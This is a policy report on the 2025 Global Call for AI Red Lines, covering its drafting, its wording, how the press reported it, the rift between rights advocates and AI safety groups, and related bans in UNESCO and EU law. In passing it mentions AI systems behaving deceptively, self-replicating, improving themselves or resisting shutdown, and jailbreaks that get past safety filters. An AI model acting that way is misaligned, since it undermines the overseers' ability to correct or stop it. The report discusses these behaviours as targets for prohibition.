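# Surveillance, impersonation and pandemics in one appeal: the 2025 AI Red Lines call and the Statement on Superintelligence

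## Two groups of AI critics and the statements they signed before 2025

The Global Call for AI Red Lines and the Statement on Superintelligence are two public appeals from the autumn of 2025 for limits on advanced artificial intelligence. The Global Call lists human rights violations alongside engineered pandemics, and the Statement lists lost civil liberties alongside human extinction. This report uses "mixed harm list" for a list that names both rights or social harms (surveillance, discrimination, deception) and catastrophic ones (pandemics, loss of control, extinction). One plausible purpose of such a list is to win over people who campaign on rights and give little weight to warnings about extinction. Whether it does so depends on two groups of AI critics who had come to distrust each other by 2023.

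### Rights advocates and AI safety groups

Rights advocates are people and organisations whose main work is human rights, civil liberties, press freedom, privacy or digital rights. They worry mostly about what governments and companies already do with AI. *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* (2023), a press release from the American media-policy group Free Press, presents a letter by 16 female and nonbinary experts, many from the Global South. They included Nighat Dad of Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). The 16 wrote that they knew firsthand the harms of AI systems that discriminate, campaigns of hate and harassment, and governments that use technology "to surveil and oppress us".

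AI safety groups work mainly to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophe or loss of control, a state in which humans can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Two of these groups, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), organised the best-known appeals of 2023. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the tradition to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both wrote about superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Yudkowsky argues that nobody could control a superintelligence built with current methods and that it would lead to human extinction. Effective altruism, a movement that treats preventing such outcomes as a moral priority, heavily influenced the field.

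Each group has a rough counterpart in university research: AI ethics for the rights advocates and AI safety research for the safety groups. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers. Injustice, racial disparity and facial recognition came up almost only in the ethics papers, and catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks almost only in the safety papers. They also had a language model score how far each paper dealt with the other field, and 95.4% of papers fell into the category they call disengagement. Roytburg and Miller counted co-authorships across 6,442 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83.1% were between authors in the same camp. The split is not total, though, since 51% of authors with at least two papers had matched keywords from both fields. These figures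 are also only indirect evidence about the people who sign appeals, because an AI ethics researcher is not necessarily a rights advocate.

The main complaint from the rights side is what Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument. Talent, money and attention are finite, so whatever goes to preventing a speculative extinction can't go to reducing harms that are already happening, which fall disproportionately on marginalised communities. Safety researchers, in turn, complained that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague for an engineer to act on. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 1.48% of ethics papers rejected the other field's framing outright, compared with 0.34% of safety papers, though only 32 papers in total did so.

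The 16 experts also objected that journalists relied on wealthy white men from North America and Western Europe to explain the dangers of AI. They published their letter in May 2023, when newspapers were profiling Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who had just left Google, about the existential threat from digital intelligence. A week earlier, the White House had invited the heads of Google and Microsoft to discuss responsible AI. Free Press added that Hinton had dismissed the concerns many of the experts raised. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* identified Elon Musk's foundation as a major donor to FLI. Margaret Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google, told Reuters that FLI's latest letter served the interests of FLI's supporters, and that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

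### The pause letter and the one-sentence statement

Mitchell was talking about the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March 2023 that now has 31,810 signatures. According to FLI's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter and consulted experts such as the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as the heads of several AI organisations. The other signatories learned of it only when FLI asked them to sign.

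The pause letter asked whether we should let machines fill our information channels with propaganda, automate away all jobs, including the fulfilling ones, build nonhuman minds that might replace us, and risk losing control of our civilisation. The first two are social harms and the last two are catastrophic, so the letter combined both kinds two and a half years before the Global Call. Its main demand was much narrower. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. A pause on future models would not stop existing ones from producing propaganda. The letter also made proposals that addressed the social harms more closely, including watermarks to tell real media from synthetic, liability for harm that AI causes, and institutions to cope with disruption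 to democracy.

It does not mention surveillance or discrimination. FLI did name discrimination and bias nine days later, in the FAQ, when answering whether it was unconcerned about present harms.

The letter's first footnote cites a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, informally known as "Stochastic Parrots", by Emily Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell. In a reply quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the four agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds overshadowed these. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they trace the harms to "people and corporations deploying automated systems" and ask regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative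 labour practices. The letter cited their work and its mixed list included part of their agenda, which might have attracted them, but they rejected it. The list also left out discrimination and surveillance, so their refusal does not show whether a fuller one would have won them over.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) released its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. In its single sentence of 22 words, the signatories say that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It does not mention propaganda, jobs or rights. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that CAIS kept the statement short and narrow because its director, Dan Hendrycks, wanted to unite experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies, and thought that a menu of 30 possible interventions would dilute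 the message.

This succeeded in attracting signatures from industry. Few people at the leading labs had signed the pause letter, but Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the sentence about extinction. So did some people who worked mainly on subjects well outside AI safety, including Laurence Tribe, the Harvard constitutional lawyer; Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister; and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later helped measure the gap between ethics and safety papers. People at DAIR disliked the statement as much as they had the pause letter. In Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker, a research engineer there, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Hendrycks replied in the same article that it would be equally reckless to ignore present harms or to attend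 only to them.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) continued to address current and future risks together. Its *FLI Open Letters* includes a joint letter of October 2023 with Encode Justice, a youth organisation, on "both present harms and emerging threats". The two groups called for three specific US policies.

### The parts of an appeal

It is easy to treat a signature as agreement with everything the organiser has published on the subject. But an appeal usually has several parts, and the signatories do not stand behind all of them equally. The preamble gives reasons. The operative demand is the sentence that says what should be done. Supporting notes are the FAQs, press releases and web pages around the signed text, which the organiser writes and can change after people have signed. Last comes the signatory list. The two appeals of 2023 divide up like this:

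| Part | Pause letter | Statement on AI Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | Propaganda, job loss, replacement by nonhuman minds, loss of control | None in the signed sentence |
| Operative demand | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority |
| Supporting notes | Discrimination, bias, misinformation, concentration of economic power, effects on labour, weapons, environmental damage | Malicious use, misinformation, disempowerment |
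| Signatory list | 31,810 names, open to anyone | More than 350 at launch, mainly executives, researchers and engineers |

People who sign a demand want something done about the harm it names. If the harm appears only in the preamble, they have accepted it as a reason, often one of several, for an action that may not address it. If it appears only in the notes, they have not endorsed anything about it. FLI's FAQ opened with a disclaimer that its answers did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views, so nobody endorsed any statement about discrimination by signing the pause letter. Misinformation was also missing from the sentence that Hendrycks and the others signed in May, though it appears in a quotation from him in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The difference also matters when people later ask what became of an appeal, because a government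 can meet or refuse a demand but not a preamble.

### When a list has drawn someone in

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signatories. Almost none of the respondents had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not share the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. Their worries ranged from disinformation and fraud to lost jobs. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed because he saw the letter as the first public statement from many technology leaders that AI is too important to leave to the free market. The sample is small and self-selected, but it shows that people who sign a warning of catastrophe may have quite different fears. The same caution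 applies to a rights advocate's signature under a mixed list of risks.

To say that a list drew somebody in, one would want answers to three questions:

1. Had they signed safety appeals before? Anyone who signed the extinction sentence in 2023 did not need a rights harm on the page in order to sign something in 2025.
2. Did they give a rights harm as their reason? Their own words, preferably from the time of signing, count for much more than a guess from their job title.
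3. Did they sign appeals with mixed lists but not narrower ones? This comes closest to an experiment, provided that they had a real chance to sign the narrower appeal.

Even good answers to all three questions leave other explanations for why someone didn't sign. Some people may never have been asked. Roose reported that CAIS first showed its one-sentence statement to a few prominent experts, and that it reached the labs from there, so a privacy lawyer's absence may have nothing to do with the wording. Others may have objected to the organiser. Mitchell objected partly to FLI and its backers, and she might have been more receptive to a similar text from a human rights organisation.

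People also sign more readily when the demand is mild. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out that the May sentence didn't say how to reduce the risk or who should be responsible for doing so. That is probably a good part of why the heads of AI labs could sign it. A mixed list of AI harms can't explain their signatures, because the sentence didn't contain one.

Rising public concern is the hardest explanation to exclude. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a joint letter to US Senate leaders on "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks" (ARI, 2026). The signatories asked for binding federal safety standards and mandatory independent audits, but did not mention surveillance or discrimination. Common Cause, Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and Consumer Reports still signed it, alongside FLI and the political arm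 of CAIS. These four groups work on democracy, consumer protection and digital policy, which is close to rights advocacy but not quite the same. Two months later, a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, again warning of catastrophe (ABC News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). If groups like these now act on a narrow list of risks, a rights advocate who first signed an appeal in 2025 may simply have developed the same concern earlier.

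Ines Moreau, an invented signatory, is a lawyer who has spent ten years suing police forces over facial recognition. In 2025 she signs an appeal covering both mass surveillance and AI-designed pathogens, having signed neither of the 2023 appeals. On the day of publication she tells a reporter that she signed because of the surveillance item. A month later a different organisation emails her an appeal only about loss of control, and she doesn't sign it. Based on these three facts, the mixed list appears to be why she signed the 2025 appeal.

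If nobody invited her to sign anything in 2023, the absence of her signature that year means very little. Both organisations asked her in 2025, so invitations cannot explain why she signed the first appeal but not the second. However, an old colleague ran the first, and she had never heard of the people behind the second. The first also asked governments to negotiate an agreement, while the second asked for an immediate ban, which a cautious lawyer might refuse to support whatever harms it listed. If she signs a letter about catastrophic risk alone in 2026, growing concern becomes a plausible explanation for her 2025 signature too. Her remark to the reporter is the only evidence that none of these possibilities weakens. Without it, her case would show only that a rights lawyer signed a mixed list. The remark makes it likely that the surveillance item was among her reasons, but it doesn't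 show that she would have refused to sign if the item had been missing.

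## What the Global Call for AI Red Lines says and how it was drafted

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the Paris non-profit French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), began drafting the Global Call for AI Red Lines in February 2025. CeSIA published it on 22 September with The Future Society, which advises governments on AI, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. The journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced it that morning at the United Nations' 80th anniversary meeting. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had already signed. In the launch press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), the organisers pointed out that their support went beyond AI scientists to "leaders in economics, human rights, and diplomacy".

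### The four paragraphs

The signed text of the Global Call for AI Red Lines has four paragraphs and fewer than 200 words. In the first paragraph, the signatories warn that AI could soon far surpass human capabilities and worsen six risks: engineered pandemics, widespread disinformation, large-scale manipulation of people (including children), national and international security concerns, mass unemployment, and systematic human rights violations.

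Of the six harms listed in the Global Call for AI Red Lines, only pandemics are plainly catastrophic. Security concerns could mean anything from espionage to nuclear war, and the other four are social or rights harms. The call doesn't specify which human rights it means or who would violate them, and it doesn't contain the words "surveillance", "discrimination" or "privacy".

The sentence also gives rights violations a cause that many rights advocates would not have chosen. In comments he posted online that autumn, Segerie attributed the risks on the list to "superhuman AI abilities." The 16 experts and "Stochastic Parrots" had focused on existing systems and the people who deploy them. A rights advocate could still sign, since more capable AI would presumably make surveillance cheaper too, but would be accepting an AI safety group's explanation of a rights harm.

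The second paragraph warns about loss of human control. The signatories write that some advanced systems have already behaved deceptively and harmfully, yet are getting more autonomy to act in the world. Many experts, including some at the forefront of development, expect meaningful human control to become increasingly difficult in the coming years. The signatories do not use the words "extinction" or "superintelligence".

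In its third paragraph, the Global Call for AI Red Lines urges governments to act before it is too late to intervene. It asks for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" that builds on existing global frameworks and AI companies' voluntary commitments, so that "all advanced AI providers" are accountable to shared thresholds. These providers are the only parties that the text would explicitly hold to account. They include OpenAI but not a police force that runs facial recognition on a city's cameras, although police forces are among the main targets of people who campaign against surveillance. The reference to existing frameworks may partly make up for this omission, because some of those frameworks restrict what governments can do with AI.

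The Global Call makes its demand in the last paragraph, where the signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, a little over 15 months after the launch, and to make sure that the lines are operational and robustly enforced. Unlike the pause letter of 2023, the Global Call leaves governments to negotiate what to prohibit. Human rights violations and engineered pandemics therefore have the same status in it, as reasons given in the preamble but not included in the demand.

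### The examples in the FAQ

The organisers define a red line in the FAQ below the signed text, not in the text itself. They define it as an internationally agreed prohibition on an AI use or behaviour that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. A use is something people do with AI, such as monitoring a whole population, while a behaviour is something an AI system itself does or can do, such as self-replication (copying itself to other machines without human authorisation).

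Mass surveillance, human impersonation and self-replication appear only in this FAQ, as examples of possible red lines. It had eight examples in autumn 2025. By July 2026, the Global Call for AI Red Lines website had ten:

| Example | Kind | What it would prohibit | Autumn 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command and control | Use | Giving AI authority over nuclear launches or critical command decisions | Yes | Unchanged |
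| Lethal autonomous weapons | Use | Killing without meaningful human control and clear accountability | Yes | Unchanged |
| Mass surveillance | Use | Social scoring and mass surveillance | Yes | Unchanged |
| Human impersonation | Use | Deceiving users into thinking that an undisclosed AI is a human | Yes | Unchanged |
| Children's safety | Use | Child sexual abuse material; hidden or manipulative interactions with minors | No | Added |
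| Superhuman persuasion | Use | Manipulating large populations with systems more persuasive than human experts | No | Added |
| Cyberattacks | Behaviour | Uncontrolled release of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure | Yes | Expanded |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Behaviour | Systems that help to develop such weapons | Yes | Unchanged |
| Self-replication | Behaviour | Systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without authorisation | Yes | Unchanged |
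| Termination principle | Behaviour | Systems that humans could not shut down at once after losing control | Yes | Unchanged |

Both new examples are social harms, and both expand on the manipulation of individuals, including children, which was in the preamble from the start. The example on children, the longest of the ten, would require developers of AI for children to assess its effects on children's rights before deployment and to keep monitoring afterwards.

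The organisers also expanded the cyber example with three minimum thresholds: tools that let novices trick people out of their passwords on a mass scale, agents that can carry out every stage of an attack on well-defended infrastructure by themselves, and systems that find and exploit unknown flaws faster than defenders can patch them. They set no similar thresholds for mass surveillance, and the FAQ still doesn't specify how much surveillance counts as "mass".

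The additions seem to reflect discussions at the organisers' own events. In the FAQ, the organisers report that participants at six workshops in five countries arrived at the same six areas: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. Mass surveillance and human impersonation are not among them. One workshop took place in December 2025 at the Athens Roundtable in London, whose agenda built partly on the Global Call, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026). The organisers describe the agreement between workshops as independent, but they convened all six, so the agreement may partly reflect whom they invited and what they asked.

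Signatories have not endorsed any of the ten examples. The organisers caution that the FAQ answers may not capture every signatory's views, and just before the examples they add that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines". They leave the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. "Does not focus on endorsing" is softer than "does not endorse", and the organisers also write that such boundaries can win broad international consensus. But a person who signed in September 2025 agreed only to the four paragraphs and could not have read the examples about children and persuasion.

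Some of the examples may have been unclear even to signatories who had studied the supporting notes. On launch day the OECD's AI policy site carried an explanatory post, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, that treats impersonation as both a use, where a person directs AI to mimic somebody's voice or face, typically for fraud, and a behaviour, where an AI system claims to be human. Developers would have to make the behaviour impossible by design. The FAQ's example concerns deception without disclosure, so a chatbot with a human name and voice would presumably comply as long as it told users it was an AI.

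The post treats surveillance in the same two ways. One prohibition would stop people from using AI to monitor public spaces. The other would require an AI agent to refuse to track its owner's neighbours, even if the owner asked it to for security. The FAQ covers only people's use of AI. A civil liberties lawyer thinking of the police and an engineer thinking of how AI agents are designed could both support "a red line on mass surveillance" but want different rules.

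### How the press reported it

Most people who heard of the Global Call probably did so through the news. Segerie counted 300 media mentions, in outlets including the BBC, The New York Times and Le Monde, and the news agencies AP and AFP covered it.

AFP's story, which ran in Malaysia as The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN*, gave some examples of red lines before quoting the list of six risks in full. The examples were AI control of nuclear arsenals, lethal autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, social scoring, cyberattacks and impersonating people. AFP accurately wrote that such examples "could be" red lines "according to those behind the campaign". Almost all of the examples it chose were uses of AI. It left out the examples about self-replication, shutdown and biological weapons, which are closest to the usual concerns of AI safety groups.

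The Verge's *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm* (2025) was less careful. Its opening sentence reported that more than 200 former heads of state, Nobel laureates and others had "all agreed on one thing", that there should be an international agreement on red lines, "for instance, not allowing AI to impersonate a human being or self-replicate". The article took one example from each side of the list and fairly introduced them with "for instance", but it did not attribute them to the organisers or mention that they come from an FAQ. Many readers probably concluded that the signatories had agreed to ban both.

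Coverage on trade and technology sites varied just as much. Computerworld's *'Redlines' call to regulate AI could complicate enterprise compliance* began with "possible AI bans" and then reported that the campaign "also wants prohibitions against autonomous self-replication". Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* mocked the status of the examples but described it correctly, reporting that the choice of red lines was "still up to governments to decide" and that the examples were not final.

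Four days after the launch, the Human Rights Research Center's *Global Leaders Sound Alarm* (2025) focused on the human rights item, presenting the call as a warning that AI could become a tool for violating human rights on a massive scale. The campaign's supporters also emphasised different things. The Verge reported that Ressa brought up the initiative at the UN while calling for an end to "Big Tech impunity", a familiar complaint among rights advocates. Stuart Russell, the founder of CHAI, made a proposal familiar among AI safety groups when he told journalists that companies could comply by "not building AGI until they know how to make it safe". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what humans can do.

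### Who worked on the text, and what they left out

In the acknowledgements on the Global Call for AI Red Lines website, the organisers credit Segerie with researching possible appeals, writing the first versions and coordinating the project until The Future Society joined in July 2025. Some of his colleagues had expected to finish within ten days of the Paris AI summit in February, but it took them more than seven months.

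The organisers chose red lines partly because the idea was popular. In a survey by Tereza Zoumpalova and Caroline Jeanmaire, red lines had more support than any other policy measure tested. Many people then commented on drafts of the statement. The organisers single out four partners: the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which had written the pause letter; ControlAI and SaferAI, which also work on AI safety; and Marc Rotenberg. An adviser from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the organisation behind the extinction sentence of 2023, also helped with strategy.

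Rotenberg is the only one of the four partners from the rights side. He founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a network of AI policy experts and human rights advocates, and had been arguing for prohibitions before Segerie started drafting. In *The AI Red Line Challenge*, Randolph and Rotenberg (2024) called fundamental rights "a good starting point for AI prohibitions". They also recalled their earlier Universal Guidelines for AI, which combined bans on secret profiling and social scoring with an obligation to terminate any system no longer under human control. The organisers of the Global Call cite these guidelines as the basis for their termination example. So at least one rights organisation had put surveillance and loss of control on the same list years earlier, without needing an AI safety group to persuade it.

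Several readers on the forum where Segerie announced the call were disappointed that it did not mention extinction. He replied that the team had "hesitated a lot" over the word but had chosen not to centre the message on it, because doing so would have kept most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. The team wanted the broadest and most influential coalition possible. He thought "losing meaningful human control" was a good substitute because loss of control comes before most of the worst scenarios, including extinction. Advisers and early signatories had also told the team that policymakers and the public find this phrase more concrete.

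Segerie did not name anyone who would have refused or give numbers from those early trials, so this is an informed guess by the person collecting the signatures. It is plausible because the signatories of the CAIS sentence were mainly people who worked on AI, and he wanted former presidents and ministers too.

He explained why he left out "extinction" but not why he included "systematic human rights violations". The search for a broad coalition would explain the inclusion just as well, and the press release's remark about human rights leaders supports this, but this is an inference. Compared with the 2023 CAIS sentence, the Global Call added a rights harm and dropped extinction, so if a rights advocate signed in 2025 but not in 2023, either change could be the reason.

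Segerie was even more opposed to putting specific red lines in the signed text. He wrote that including one would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project". The core team could not agree on how to word them, and he thought some versions would do more harm than good. Dan Hendrycks had kept policy proposals out of the CAIS sentence for a similar reason.

### Habryka's objection

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, told Segerie that he was glad about the project overall but had found it confusing. As he read, he kept expecting the next paragraph to contain a red line. He argued that everyone would like clear lines and that the hard part is deciding where they should be. Without that, in his view, the Global Call amounted to asking governments to govern AI well by the end of 2026.

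When Segerie pointed him to the FAQ, Habryka answered that the examples did not help. To him a red line is a clear, identifiable threshold that triggers drastic action when somebody crosses it, and almost none of the examples has one. Current AI systems already give slightly more than zero help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon, so that line has arguably been crossed. Governments already use AI for mass surveillance, and plenty of systems already impersonate humans. Models get steadily better on tests of self-replication, with no obvious score at which to stop. To show how little the format rules out, he made up three red lines of his own:

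- a ban on deploying AI that endangers a substantial share of the population's jobs;
- a ban on deploying AI that gives out inaccurate information or that people use for propaganda;
- a ban on developing AI that takes water from nearby communities with a shortage.

Habryka thought all three were terrible policies with no clear trigger, and expected most of the campaign's supporters to oppose them. But he could not identify what distinguished them from the examples in the FAQ. He concluded that the organisers wanted a fairly narrow set of policies but had described it so loosely that people "thought they were signing off on drastically different things". He expected this to cause confusion and conflict later, and became less sure the project had been a good idea.

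Segerie replied that the call was a first step and that finding the best red lines was the second. He also denied that the call was generic. The signatories ask for an international agreement rather than a law in one state, and for hard prohibitions rather than more testing. They want all of this, including enforcement, by a fixed date. They name the risks and propose starting by harmonising the danger thresholds that AI companies have already set for themselves.

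He accepted that there is a grey area but argued that governments can set a threshold where nature does not provide one. He compared this to nuclear power and aviation, where he said the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year for a given plant or plane. That number is arbitrary, and regulators could have added or removed a zero, but it matters more that they picked one and hold the industry to it.

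### Which points hold up

Part of the disagreement is about the meaning of "red line". Habryka means a tripwire, which is useless if everyone is already past it. The organisers mean a prohibition, and governments often prohibit things that people are already doing. The Chemical Weapons Convention, one of the precedents in the FAQ, required the countries that joined it to destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of existing weapons. Governments can therefore ban AI mass surveillance even though they already use it, and most rights advocates would call that use the reason for a ban. Habryka's point works better against the examples about future capabilities, where the purpose of a red line is to warn before the danger arrives.

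Habryka's complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. Six months before the launch, a World Economic Forum article (2025) proposed that a good red line should be clear enough to measure, obviously unacceptable to cross, and universal. The call's examples mostly meet the second criterion. Few governments would openly defend helping terrorists to make a pathogen, and the organisers note that all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a text against social scoring and mass surveillance. The three parodies have no such backing, which is the difference Habryka was looking for. But "mass surveillance" is little clearer than "a substantial share of the population's jobs".

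Some of the examples are vaguer than others. An inspector could quickly check whether a chatbot has told its user that it is an AI. The explanatory post on the OECD site makes a similar case for self-replication, which involves identifiable actions such as copying. But the example in the FAQ would prohibit systems that are *capable* of copying or significantly improving themselves, and, as Habryka argued, capability comes in degrees.

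The parodies also resemble the Global Call more than Segerie acknowledged. He defended it as specific because it names its risks, and two of those risks are mass unemployment and widespread disinformation. Habryka's bans on job losses and misinformation are crude attempts to turn these two risks into red lines. If the bans look absurd, it is because some of the harms in the preamble, however serious, don't suit an absolute prohibition.

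A threshold can be arbitrary and still useful, as the comparison with aviation shows. Segerie has not kept to one number. His follow-up research agenda of November 2025, *AI Red Lines*, gives the aviation standard as about one catastrophic system failure in a billion flight hours. For an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year, that is roughly 3 in a million per year, about 30 times stricter than the figure in his reply to Habryka. This does not undermine his argument, since he had said that a zero more or less would not matter.

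It is hard to apply because the risks are hard to measure. Aircraft engineers can estimate failure rates from component tests and a long record of flights. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, and Segerie writes in the same agenda that the state of the art in modelling AI risks is "currently bad". According to the post on the OECD site, developers of large language models probably cannot show that their systems will stay within a given red line. The post's answer is that regulators should set the standard anyway and let developers work out how to meet it, as they do with nuclear power. The position is coherent, but it would amount to a ban on many current systems, probably much more than most signatories had in mind.

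The comparison also doesn't fit the rights examples. It makes sense to limit how often an accident such as a plane crash may happen, but governments carry out mass surveillance on purpose, so a limit such as a probability of 1 in 10,000 per year would not make sense for it. A surveillance ban instead needs to define what is prohibited in legal terms, based on how many people are watched, in which places, for what purpose, and with whose permission.

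In place of the examples, Segerie offered Habryka four more precise candidates, on systems that might kill everyone, superintelligence, AI that speeds up AI research, and AI that can break into well-defended computer systems. The agenda of November 2025 suggests starting with two company thresholds for automated AI research and focusing "only on those that pose severe international risks", which might exclude a government that spies on its own citizens. When the organisers have tried to make red lines precise, they have worked mostly on those for catastrophic risks.

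Habryka's prediction about confusion has held up best. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, signed the call because he thought people had "done too little to face the risks". In *AI red lines*, he added that he could not fully endorse the word "soon" and saw the behaviour of current models differently. Such disagreement is ordinary for a public appeal, and the signatories of the pause letter disagreed with their text far more, but it becomes a problem when somebody uses the signatures to support a particular line.

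Segerie came close to doing this in the summer of 2026. In *Charbel-Raphael's Shortform*, his running page of short posts, he warned against letting AI systems improve themselves under current conditions. He wrote that "It has always been a clear red line" and that this was why the signatories of the Global Call, including 12 Nobel laureates, had urged governments to act by the end of 2026. Self-improvement appears in the FAQ, as half of the self-replication example, but not in the text the laureates signed. A privacy campaigner would be equally justified in citing the same 12 laureates as supporters of a ban on mass surveillance.

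## Mass surveillance, impersonation, biological weapons and self-replication as prohibitions

Most of the example prohibitions in the FAQ of the Global Call for AI Red Lines come from earlier documents. UN member states negotiated one, computer scientists wrote another at a meeting in Beijing, and privacy advocates wrote a third. The Global Call changes some of the wording, which affects who would have to obey each prohibition and whether anyone could notice a breach.

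### Who has to obey

A prohibition on a use binds the people who run an AI system. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, the explanatory post on the OECD site, describes a system that may be able to monitor a public square but that nobody may deploy for that purpose. A prohibition on a behaviour binds the developer, who must build the system to refuse even when a user explicitly orders the behaviour or tries a jailbreak (a prompt written to get past its safety filters).

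In the World Economic Forum's *AI Red Lines*, Stuart Russell and eight co-authors expected governments to police prohibited uses of AI mainly by punishing violations afterwards, as with other human conduct, and to regulate some behaviours of AI systems in advance through design requirements. Punishment may deter a shop from secretly running face recognition on its customers, but it would do little about a system that had already spread to thousands of computers.

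Either users or developers can be responsible for surveillance and impersonation, which is presumably why the OECD post has one version of each prohibition for users and another for developers. EU lawmakers made the same distinction in July 2026, when they amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, to ban realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Under the new text, as set out in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a user breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such images. A developer breaks it by selling a system intended for this, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly makes such images and lacks reasonable safeguards.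 Developers have a better chance of meeting this standard than the stricter one in the OECD post, which requires that the system never cross the line.

### Mass surveillance

The organisers of the Global Call suggest "prohibiting the use of AI systems for social scoring and mass surveillance" and add that all 193 member states of UNESCO have adopted this. The states adopted something close to it in November 2021, when they agreed in UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". The sentence ends a paragraph about proportionality, in which they also agreed that anyone using AI should have a legitimate aim and a method proportionate to it. They did not define social scoring or mass surveillance there.

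This is weaker than a prohibition. The states recommended that each of them apply the whole document "on a voluntary basis" and monitor its own policies according to its own conditions. They suggested doing this through an ethics commission or an observatory, but required neither. A few days after the vote, Inter Press Service pointed out that the 193 states include some known to use AI for this kind of surveillance. In the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*, Gabriela Ramos, UNESCO's lead spokeswoman for the text, called such technologies invasive and a violation of human rights, but did not name any country that used them.

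According to UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the Director-General set up an expert group in March 2020, which worked online because of the pandemic and had a first version by early May. Experts nominated by governments then negotiated the final text in April and June 2021. UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021) counts about 300 participants representing 102 member states, so just over half of the countries that adopted the surveillance sentence took part in the negotiations.

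Privacy advocates had proposed a stricter ban on social scoring three years earlier. In The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), they wrote that no national government shall keep "a general-purpose score on its citizens or residents". According to the explanatory memorandum, the ban singles out governments because competition and regulation might restrain a company that scores people, but nothing would counterbalance a score assigned by the state.

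The AI Act comes closest to an enforceable version of the surveillance red line, although it does not prohibit "mass surveillance" by name. According to the text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, it prohibits social scoring only if the score leads to people being treated badly in an unrelated context or out of proportion to what they did. A housing office that used AI to rank applicants by their social media behaviour would probably break this rule, but a bank that scored customers on how they repaid earlier loans probably would not. The Act also forbids building face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or CCTV, and sorting people by biometric data to infer their race, politics, religion or sexual orientation.

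Its rule on live biometric identification comes closest to what most people would call mass surveillance. In practice this mostly means police comparing faces on a live camera feed with a database. They may not do it in public places except for three purposes:

- searching for missing people, or for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack;
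- finding a suspect in certain listed crimes, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

Even then, the police need permission from a judge or an independent authority. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database, and use it only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. In an emergency they can start at once and ask for permission within 24 hours. If permission is refused, they must stop immediately and delete everything they collected. A member state also has to pass a law before its police can use any of the three exceptions, so a country can keep a complete ban.

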